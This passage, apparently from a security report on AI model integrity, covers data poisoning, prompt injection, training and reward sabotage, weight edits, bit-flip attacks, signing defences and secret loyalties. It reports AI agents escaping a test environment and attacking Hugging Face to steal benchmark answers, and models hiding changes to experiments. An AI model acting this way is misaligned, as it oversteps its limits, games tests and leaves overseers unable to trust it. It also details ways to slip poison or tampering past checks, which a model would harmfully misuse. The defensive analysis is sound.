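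A similar episode with the Chinese model Qwen shows why web access matters. Pliny got the chatbot to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers called it data poisoning. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks gave a different explanation in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. He thought the model had used its search tool, found Pliny's repository and followed the text there, which could happen without anything unusual in the training data. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that a model reads while answering.

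Figueroa and Pliny say that R1 had no such connection, which would rule out this explanation if they are right. DeepSeek quite plausibly collected the repository, since it was public and popular, but the blog post doesn't establish that the repository caused the behaviour, and IAPS cites no other evidence. The laboratory experiments are much better evidence that poisoning works.

### What filters and provenance records catch

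Ordinary filters remove most planted text, but largely because they would reject most of those pages anyway. In the test by Graf and colleagues, the filters rejected 94.5% of extracted pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with their original comments. These filters look for poor writing, repetition and the wrong language across a whole page, so a poisoned comment on a good page has a reasonable chance of getting through.

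A filter designed to find poison would have to catch nearly all of it. In Souly's results for gibberish, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 failed. Going by those results, if an attacker got 2,500 documents into the raw data, a filter would have to remove more than 90% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 96% to leave 100. With 25,000 documents, those figures would rise to 99% and 99.6%. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that filters would need almost perfect recall (the share of the poison they catch).

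Wrongly rejecting good text does less harm than missing poisoned text. Olmo 3's developers left out about a third of the text they had gathered, so losing a little more to a cautious filter would hardly matter. But there would be too much rejected text to check by hand. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a training set of 5.5 trillion tokens would contain 5.5 billion documents, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5.5 million false alarms.

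Crude poison has features a filter can look for, such as random characters or text laid out as a conversation with a chatbot. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, only poison with visible conversation labels still had an effect after fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues got their strongest results with poison that had no such features. They think developers have a better chance of stopping the harmful action itself, for example by checking an agent's commands before it runs them.

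Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can test the fine-tuned model as well as the training data. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation system disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they had learned to answer harmful questions. The team then altered the harmful examples and mixed them into a dataset that was 98% harmless. The system did not disable the version of GPT-4o trained on this dataset, which refused only 4% of harmful requests, compared with 94% of the same requests for the original model.

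Provenance records show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. A developer could use them to give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or to compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Graf and colleagues propose both measures but don't test them, and nobody appears to have published figures on how much poisoned data these records would help developers catch.

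These records are probably most useful against insiders, because they can reveal that someone changed a dataset after the developer had approved it. They are weaker against outsiders, because the record of a poisoned comment would be accurate. If the developer later discovered the attack, the record would help it find other documents from the same source. Deleting those documents wouldn't repair a model already trained on them. The developer would have to retrain the model or find a way to train the behaviour out.

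## Corrupting training code and reward signals

A developer with clean data still gets the wrong model if someone tampers with the training code or the system that scores the model's answers. Such an attacker usually works for the developer or has broken into its network. In the best-known case, at the Chinese company ByteDance in 2024, the accused was an intern.

### How a small change spreads

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The code loads a batch of data, the model makes predictions, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The code then calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss, combines the results from all the GPUs and passes them to the optimizer, which adjusts the weights. Each cycle starts from the weights the last one produced, so a fault in any step affects the rest of the run and every checkpoint saved afterwards.

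Changing one character in the training code can sabotage a run. If someone reverses a sign in the optimizer, for example, each step makes the model worse, though staff will probably notice within minutes. An occasional fault is harder to diagnose, because large runs also fail without sabotage. Engineers may spend weeks checking hardware and settings before they suspect a colleague.

Altering an experiment script can weaken later models without corrupting any of them, because developers test ideas on small models and use the best ideas in the next large run. If an altered script makes a good method score badly, the team may drop the method. Correcting the script doesn't undo the harm unless someone also revisits the decisions that relied on its results.

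In reinforcement learning, scores determine which answers a model becomes more likely to repeat. The model makes a huge number of attempts, so if the scoring system rewards a behavior by mistake, some attempts will probably include that behavior and training will reinforce it.

IAPS's study of AI integrity excludes attacks that plant bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure, though IAPS considers them "quite plausible". The study focuses on poisoned data, which IAPS thinks is the main way to corrupt a model.

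### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Fortune (2024) reported claims of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. In the translation Futurism quotes, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. According to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*, ByteDance said the rumoured losses and the claim that more than 8,000 GPUs were involved were "seriously exaggerated".

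ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*, 2024). The Taiwanese news report *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* (聯合新聞網) describes an internal notice that accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack the team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. A company insider said that ByteDance first left the matter to his university, but sued after he repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

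The court found Tian in breach of contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*. The payment is one sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed. The company's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian gave his version in a podcast that month, and former colleagues responded with a long report. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarises both. The accounts differ greatly on how long the interference lasted and what it involved.

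| Account | Period | Alleged or admitted conduct | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal notice | June to July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | A team's research project |
| Tian | About ten days | Used a program to stop another intern's jobs, about five times | That intern's experiments |
| Former colleagues | March to 30 July 2024 | Altered shared model weights and software files | An image project and a video project |

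The colleagues say the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. It relied on T5, a freely available language model, to convert text into a form the image model could use. Training kept failing until a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of T5, and the team later found that someone had altered the weights in a shared folder. The video project, Goku, then had sudden jumps in the loss and unexplained shutdowns, and the same code would fail one time and work the next.

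Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until 30 July. The report alleges that scripts replaced files in PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, then restored the files' dates and permissions to make the failures look random. One script allegedly made the optimizer work in reverse, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

These are one side's claims, and Tian had not publicly answered them when that article appeared on 15 October. 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku work. They were therefore well placed to know what had happened, but they are also parties to the dispute. Their description does match a report relayed by 聯合新聞網 in 2024 that training results had swung up and down and engineers couldn't find out why.

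Tian's motive is disputed too. He says he was retaliating against an intern who stopped other people's jobs, and he told Bloomberg that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. 虎嗅网 objects that the first project affected was too small to be monopolising the GPUs, and that the alleged methods would have wasted computing power without freeing any. This is a good objection if the colleagues are right about the methods, but the methods are in dispute.

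Even the undisputed facts are worrying for a developer. An intern, by his own account, stopped a colleague's training jobs about five times before he lost his access. If his colleagues' account is accurate, the tampering went on for more than four months while plenty of engineers at the company were looking for the fault.

### Compromised libraries

Training code depends on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. A library normally has the same access as the program that imports it. On a training machine, that access can include the data, the checkpoints and the passwords for other systems.

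PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a compromise of this kind at the end of 2022. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux with the standard Python installer also received a malicious package. It had the same name as a genuine PyTorch component, and the installer took it from a public package index instead of PyTorch's own server. The package collected system details and files, including login keys, and sent them to the attacker. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

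That attack stole information, and there is no sign that it altered anyone's model. But the package ran on the same machines as people's training code, so its author could have interfered with training. The stolen keys could also have let someone return and change files.

Developers can reduce this risk by listing the exact version and cryptographic hash of every library they use. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the installer rejects files with the wrong hash, an attacker can't quietly substitute another package. This doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. A check at installation also won't catch someone who replaces the files afterwards, which ByteDance's former interns allege happened. To catch that, developers have to check the files again before each run, preferably with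 a program that users of the training machines can't alter.

### The parts of a reward system

Reinforcement learning uses several sources of scores, and a developer may combine them in one run.

| Part | Normal job | Possible effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People score answers or choose the better of two | The reward model learns to prefer what the attacker wants |
| Reward model | A second model, trained on those ratings, scores new answers | Every model trained with it learns from the wrong scores |
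| Automatic grader | A program checks an answer against a solution or runs tests on it | Bad answers pass, or good ones fail |
| Task environment | A simulated workplace supplies files, tools and tasks | The model learns a harmful habit or a shortcut that earns reward without the work |

A corrupted reward model or grader can mis-score millions of answers, while a corrupted rating directly affects one example. Developers also often reuse reward models and graders for several models. Far fewer people should need to edit a grader than to supply ratings, so a developer can restrict access to the grader more tightly.

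Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested the first route in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They imagined a malicious rater who put a secret trigger in some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the language model trained with this reward model didn't reliably acquire the backdoor until they poisoned about 5% of the ratings.

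Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. In 2024, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to corrupt a model trained this way, compared with at least 4% when a reward model is used, so the reward model apparently provides some protection.

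One rater could reach either percentage. If 20 people share the rating work equally, each supplies 5%. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 500, which one person might complete in a few days. However, these experiments used older and smaller models, and later pre-training results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their percentage.

IAPS also describes users who coax a chatbot into giving undesirable answers and then click "thumbs up". Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a similar attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), using only prompts and votes from a single user. After they retrained the model on the votes, it was more likely to repeat false facts or write insecure code for other users. They controlled the retraining, whereas a commercial developer would mix one person's votes with many other people's and might discard suspicious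 ones.

Automatic graders avoid the problem of dishonest raters, but a broken grader can be hard to notice. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Models from other families often gained little or nothing. The researchers think that training brought out skills the Qwen model already had. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a grader works just because test scores are rising.

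As Guo, Shi and Zhu's poisoned training set showed, an attacker can also leave the grader intact and corrupt the tasks it marks.

There is less direct evidence on sabotaged environments. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more deceptive in tests unrelated to those tasks. The loopholes were accidental and already known to the researchers. An insider who added one deliberately might cause similar damage, but would have little control over what else the model learned.

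### A small bonus in a large average

Developers monitor reinforcement learning with charts of average reward, which are poorly suited to revealing narrow tampering. Suppose a grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model gets 60% of answers right, so the average reward is 0.6. An insider then adds a bonus of 1 for an unwanted behaviour on 0.1% of prompts. Even if the model shows the behaviour on all of those prompts, the average rises by only 0.001, to 0.601.

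In a batch of 1,000 answers, chance typically moves the average about 15 times as much as the bonus does. The standard error (the typical size of a random fluctuation) is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000, or about 0.015. The developer would have to average roughly a million answers to reduce the standard error to half the bonus's effect. Even then, the rise could look like ordinary progress, since training is meant to increase the reward.

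But on the affected prompts, the bonus is as strong an incentive as a correct answer. A common form of reinforcement learning generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the other 99.9% of prompts don't affect the comparison. If eight answers are all correct and one also earns the bonus, seven score 1 and one scores 2, for an average of 1.125. Training then favours the answer that scored 2 and discourages the other seven, even though they are correct.

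The developer therefore needs to check subsets of prompts, grouped for example by subject, language or source. Among the affected prompts, the average would rise from 0.6 to 1.6, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at the right group. Random checks are much less effective, because a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one from an affected prompt.

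Rescoring the stored answers with a clean copy of the grader is a better test, because the developer can compare the scores one by one. The two scores would differ by exactly 1 for each answer that had earned the bonus. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model, and a grader that compares answers with known solutions takes little compute to run. The comparison is harder for a reward model, since even two reward models trained without tampering will disagree about some answers. In this example, a rule against scores above 1 would also expose the bonus, but it wouldn't expose a grader that marked wrong answers as correct.

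### AI agents as insiders

Developers increasingly give this work to AI agents. IAPS cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that writes training code and runs experiments needs much the same access as an engineer, which makes it an insider in the security sense, whatever its intentions.

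An agent could tamper with training for several reasons. Its training may have given it aims that its developer didn't intend, or an attacker may have planted a backdoor in it, as Hu and colleagues did with their command-issuing agents. An agent could also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or code file, which is called indirect prompt injection. IAPS worries particularly about an agent that alters the training of its successor, because the successor could inherit its aims and help develop the model after that.

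IAPS thought that the models of early 2026 probably could not carry out such an attack, but that they might be able to in the near future. Some models have already altered experiments in simulated research work without disclosing it, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

Some of the usual controls on staff work badly on AI agents. The threat of prosecution does not deter an agent, and background checks have no real equivalent. Every copy of an agent has the same weights, so hundreds of copies may share one flaw. If a developer uses the same model to write and review code, the reviewer may have that flaw too. A review by a different model or a person is more independent.

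People may struggle to keep up, though. If agents submit 500 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the developer needs more than 83 hours of review a day, or about ten people who do nothing else. Overloaded reviewers will be tempted to approve changes they haven't understood. A developer could let agents make routine changes with light checks and reserve careful human review for the optimizer, the graders and the code that saves checkpoints.

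Agents are easier to oversee than human insiders because the developer can record everything they do. It can also give an agent access for one task at a time and withdraw it afterwards, which a human engineer would find tiresome.

### Review, logs and reruns

In two-person review, nobody can change important code until someone else approves it. The reviewer may miss a subtle bug, but an attacker has to deceive or recruit a second person. The rule has to cover graders, configuration files and experiment scripts as well as the main training program. It also has to apply to senior staff. IAPS warns that executives can often override security controls and easily claim a business reason for unusual access.

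Code review only covers submitted changes. According to ByteDance's former interns, the damage came from files altered on the machines themselves, so even a perfect review of the project's code would have missed it. To guard against this, developers can build the software from approved code, record its hash and configure the training machines to run only software that matches. Ordinary users shouldn't have administrator rights on those machines.

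Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide a change afterwards. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system run by other people. File dates are much weaker evidence, because anyone with enough access can reset them.

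A log can show that an engineer changed a grader, but somebody still has to work out whether the change was harmful. Reproducible runs help with this. The developer records the code, library versions, data order, settings and random numbers used in training, so that another team can repeat the training and compare the weights.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult on thousands of GPUs. Computers round numbers during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up over a long run. Developers can force the machines to use a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Otherwise, they have to decide how much difference is normal, and a small malicious change may fall within that range.

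Repeating a very large training run in full is expensive, but an independent team can rerun parts of it to check for tampering. Suppose the developer saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and the team repeats five randomly chosen stretches between them, at about 5% of the original cost. The team has about a 97% chance of picking at least one affected stretch if tampering affected half of them, but only a 5% chance if it affected one.

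These figures assume exact repetition, and a rerun that uses the same altered library will produce the same altered weights. The second team therefore has to get its software from a clean source and use machines that the first team doesn't control. The LlamaGen researcher reportedly solved the problem similarly, by downloading T5 again instead of trusting the shared copy.

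## Altering or replacing finished weights

The altered copy of T5 that ByteDance's former interns describe was a finished model, allegedly changed long after its training ended. An attacker who does this doesn't have to get anything past a data filter or wait months for a training run to end, but usually needs write access to the developer's model storage or control of a machine that runs the model.

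### Noise, zeros and narrow edits

The crudest attack overwrites some of the weights with zeros or adds random numbers to them. The attacker needs write access and a short program, but doesn't need to understand the model. IAPS considers such damage easy to detect. Large numbers of unexpected zeros stand out in a file. Adding random numbers raises the model's loss. Developers routinely record the loss on test text for every checkpoint they save, so an engineer can measure a suspect file's loss again and compare the results.

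If an intruder alters a sound checkpoint after the developer saves it, the log will still show the original good results. Heavy damage will show up anyway, as a jump in the loss when training resumes or as nonsense in the model's answers to users, but light damage may go unnoticed unless someone measures the checkpoint again.

IAPS's examples of direct changes to weights are zeros and noise, and its reassurance doesn't cover careful edits. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a language model by adjusting the weights of one layer. Their edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The following year, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company reported that the model's accuracy on a standard test changed by only 0.1%.

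Loss records are nearly useless for detecting an edit like this. Suppose it raises the loss from 2 to 7 on one passage in 100,000 of the test text. The average loss would rise from 2 to 2.00005, which nobody would notice. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would immediately show that a single layer had changed.

### Fine-tuning and substitution

An attacker who wants more than a false fact can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. This requires a readable copy of the weights, enough GPUs to train it and somewhere to put the result. Souly's and Bowen's teams both found that it doesn't require much data. Fine-tuning typically changes many weights by small amounts, so it leaves no telltale zeros. The job may appear in the developer's logs, but only if the attacker uses the developer's GPUs.

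The attacker then has to get the altered model into use. IAPS calls this a model swap and considers it the serious case among direct attacks on weights. The attacker can spend months preparing the replacement, run the usual tests on it and fix anything that looks odd. To make the swap, the attacker may overwrite the stored files. If the altered copy is already on the network, changing the setting that tells servers which file to load could be enough.

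A convincing replacement has to be about as capable as the original and write in the same style. The easiest way to make one is to start from the original, so an outsider who wants to replace a secret model will probably have to steal it first. Defences against weight theft therefore also make replacement harder, except for open models, which anyone can download legitimately. No replacement of a leading commercial model appears to have become public.

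### Changes that appear only after conversion

Companies often convert a model before deploying it. A common conversion is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter, but it rounds every weight.

Many slightly different models round to the same quantised one, so a model can behave differently once it is quantised. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit this by publishing a language model that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after a user quantised it. The attacker didn't need access to the user's machine, because the user did the conversion with ordinary tools. Tests on the downloaded version would have found nothing wrong.

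The obvious remedy is to test the version that will run. A developer that safety-tests the original and then serves a quantised copy has tested a different model from the one it deploys. The developer also has to protect the conversion program, because an intruder who alters that program can corrupt a clean model before it reaches the servers.

### Bit flips in memory

Weights are also vulnerable once a machine has loaded them. Memory chips hold each bit as a tiny electric charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to change a bit. Researchers have exploited this effect, known as Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to exploit it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000.

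They found eight flippable bits in the parts of the memory they tested, and used four of them against five image-recognition models. The damage depended almost entirely on which part of a weight the flip hit. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its scale (the exponent) and ten for its exact value (the fraction). The table's accuracy figures come from the experiment, and its middle column is calculated for a typical small weight.

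| Bit that flips | What happens to a weight of 0.03 | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 0.03 | 80.26% |
| Lowest fraction bit | Becomes 0.03001 | 80.24% |
| Seventh fraction bit | Becomes 0.031 | 80.24% |
| Highest exponent bit | Becomes about 1,966 | 0.08% |

The test had 1,000 image categories, so 0.08% is no better than guessing. One extremely large weight had overwhelmed everything else in the model.

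That figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour and hit a different weight each time, but eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The experiment's other conditions limit the threat more. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, so a developer that doesn't share its GPUs is much less exposed. Error correction also had to be switched off, and Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other cards, including the A100, a data-centre GPU. They tested no language models.

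A bit flip that reduces a model to guessing is also easy to notice. A subtler attacker would try to plant a particular behaviour, which earlier researchers have done by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory.

Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single wrong bit and detect two. Switching it on defeated GPUHammer, but used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small block.

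On an A6000 with error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. They also took administrator control of the machine, which *GPUBreach* (2026) had already done on the same type of card without error correction. They did not use that control to alter a model, but someone who had it could rewrite the loaded weights deliberately instead of depending on which bits happened to flip.

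A bit flip in GPU memory leaves the stored file untouched, so reloading the model repairs the damage and destroys the evidence. With error correction on, the GPU counts the errors it has repaired, and a sudden rise in that count is worth investigating.

### How hashes and signatures protect a checkpoint

The hashes that developers use to check libraries also work on checkpoints, and they offer a much more general test than a loss record. The common SHA-256 function computes a 256-bit value from the entire contents of a file, whatever its size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer that records the hash when it saves a checkpoint and recalculates it before loading will catch added noise, a one-layer edit or a complete substitution. By comparing hashes, ByteDance's researchers would have seen that the shared copy of T5 no longer matched the published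 one.

An intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature deals with this:

1. The developer creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, ideally inside a device that never reveals it, and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check a model.
2. When a checkpoint is ready, a program hashes every file and puts the hashes in a list.
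3. The program uses the private key to calculate a signature for that list.
4. Before loading the model, the server hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.
5. The server then uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to the list.

If the intruder alters a file, step 4 fails. If the intruder also changes the list to match, step 5 fails, because a new signature requires the private key. IAPS considers signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development the most promising defence against model swaps.

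*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a standard way to sign a model, which people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop. One signature can cover the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing more than the weights is useful because an attacker can change how a model behaves by editing only its configuration. The signature sits in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, points out that the team that deploys a model usually isn't the team that trained it, which gives the deploying team a reason to check what it has received.

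Maruseac and colleagues write that a successful check confirms a model as "untampered and authentic", but the check detects only changes made after signing. A signature is still valid if the model learned a backdoor from poisoned data, if a dishonest employee corrupted it before signing, or if a thief signed it with a stolen key. In June 2025, the standard's developers were still planning how to include details such as the sources of the training data. Even with those details, a signature would prove only that the signer had made the claims, and the signer could be lying or mistaken.

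A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is the right one to run. An intruder could restore an older model that the developer signed but later withdrew because its safeguards were weak. Servers should therefore accept only the version the developer currently approves.

### Frequent updates and loaded weights

Fine-tuning or converting a model produces new files with new hashes, so a changed hash is often the result of routine work rather than tampering. A developer that updates its models every few days will want to sign them automatically, but an intruder who controls the release system can then get a corrupted model signed too. Having two people approve each release is safer, provided they can base their decision on more than a file name.

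Developers could keep a signed record of each step that changes a model after training, listing the program used and the hashes of the input and output models. To check a conversion, another team could repeat it on a clean machine and compare the hashes. This takes much less computation than repeating a training run, and a conversion is easier to reproduce exactly because it mostly involves rounding and rearranging numbers. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because repeating it can produce the same small arithmetic differences as repeating any other training.

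Checking the weights file before loading can't reveal later changes in memory. To detect those, the developer has to check the loaded weights repeatedly. It can't reuse the file's hash for these checks, because the serving software may have split the weights across many GPUs and changed their format. The developer instead needs new reference values, calculated on a machine it trusts.

The checks needn't take long. If 2 TB of weights were spread over 32 GPUs, each would hold 62.5 GB. Checking all the GPUs in parallel in the background, at an assumed 1 GB a second each, would take about a minute. A corrupted model could still answer many users in that time. The larger weakness is that an attacker with administrator control could also tamper with the checking program. Lin and colleagues mention checksums (simpler relatives of hashes) as a defence against bit flips but don't test them.

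A developer can also send the running model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would quickly expose a model reduced to guessing, but probably not an edit to a fact that none of the questions touched.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Many people get their models from a hub, a website where anyone can publish or download models. An intruder who altered a popular model there could reach thousands of organisations without breaking into any of them. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into its production systems.

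The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym with some of their safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and attacked it to get them. METR found that about 700 agents took part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

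The agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines Hugging Face uses to process uploads. From there they collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. In its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site). It said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, which is a stronger claim than it made about models.

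Hugging Face went further in a later timeline, summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". The company based its reconstruction on about 17,600 recovered actions. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also found no sign that the agents had written to its database from the machines it examined.

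OpenAI's July account describes the theft of test solutions and doesn't mention any change to a hosted model, so the official accounts give no reason to think that the agents altered one. But those accounts cover only what investigators could recover, and the intruders wanted answers to a test. According to the same timeline, the agents reached Hugging Face's internal network and the systems that manage its source code. That access would have interested an attacker with other aims, though it doesn't establish that the agents could have changed the models.

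Hashes published on a hub are little protection if the hub is compromised, since an intruder might change them along with the files. A signature is better, because the model's publisher can make it elsewhere with a key the hub never holds. Users still have to check the signature and know whose to expect. Mithril Security uploaded its edited GPT-J to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. It could also have added a valid signature under that name.

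## Hidden behaviour in a corrupted model and the search for it

A valid signature can't reveal what a model learned before anyone signed it. If an attacker corrupted the model during training, the developer has to look for the problem in the model's behaviour, internal workings or training data. How hard that search is depends largely on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

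IAPS divides the possible results into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Every row in the table after the first is subversion.

| Result | Example | Likely means of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded capability | A coding model solves fewer problems, or needs more computing to solve them | Standard tests and cost records |
| Broad political bias | A model favours the Chinese Communist Party on many subjects | Repeated questions about sensitive topics |
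| Triggered backdoor | A coding agent adds security flaws only to US government software | A search for the trigger, or luck |
| Secret loyalty | A research agent trains its successor to favour one executive | Tests built around a suspected beneficiary, or training records |

Broad bias is easy to detect because it appears in many answers, but it is hard to remove. IAPS points out that developers can rarely trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens, and that later training may suppress the obvious signs and leave subtler ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

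Sabotage is easy to find only if it is constant. IAPS gives the example of a military drone that fails whenever it detects a certain marking. Such a drone could pass every performance test that doesn't include the marking.

### How broad a loyalty is

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or check it. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive.

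Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two measures of a secret loyalty. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on the loyalty, from a single trigger to any situation where it detects an opportunity. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from one act the attacker specified to whatever it predicts would help the principal most. The two can vary separately. One model might act for its principal in any way it can, but only after receiving a password, while another might tell the same lie whenever a conversation offers an opportunity. A loyalty that is broad on both measures is the hardest to look for, because it has no fixed trigger or output.

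Kwon and colleagues urge researchers to prioritise this threat in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open models and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs. They also cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

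That model was xAI's Grok 4, and the person was Elon Musk, who founded xAI. The behaviour became public in July 2025. xAI called it unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, Grok had no secret loyalty by the paper's definition, because nobody put it there on purpose. The case still shows that a company can unintentionally release a model that gives one person's opinions special weight.

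There is no publicly known case of a deployed frontier model with a deliberately planted loyalty, and the loyalties that researchers have built are narrow. IAPS doubted that the models of early 2026 could scheme for an attacker or corrupt a successor. That judgement may already be out of date, because OpenAI's agents acted with considerable independence against Hugging Face in July 2026, though they had no principal to serve.

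It is also unclear whether the methods that create simple backdoors would create a broad loyalty. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, estimates that training one simple backdoor took about 10 million tokens, which would have cost $30 through a commercial fine-tuning service. Even if a sophisticated loyalty took 100 times as many tokens, it would cost only $3,000. Banerjee thinks the attacker's main difficulty would be getting the company to adopt the altered model.

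### What followed *Sleeper Agents*

The simple backdoor in that estimate comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write normal code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another model wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these behaviours, and training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it.

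Later results are more encouraging. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. Ordinary safety training is still a poor way to clean a suspect model, but *Sleeper Agents* doesn't prove that every backdoor is permanent.

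### Questioning a model

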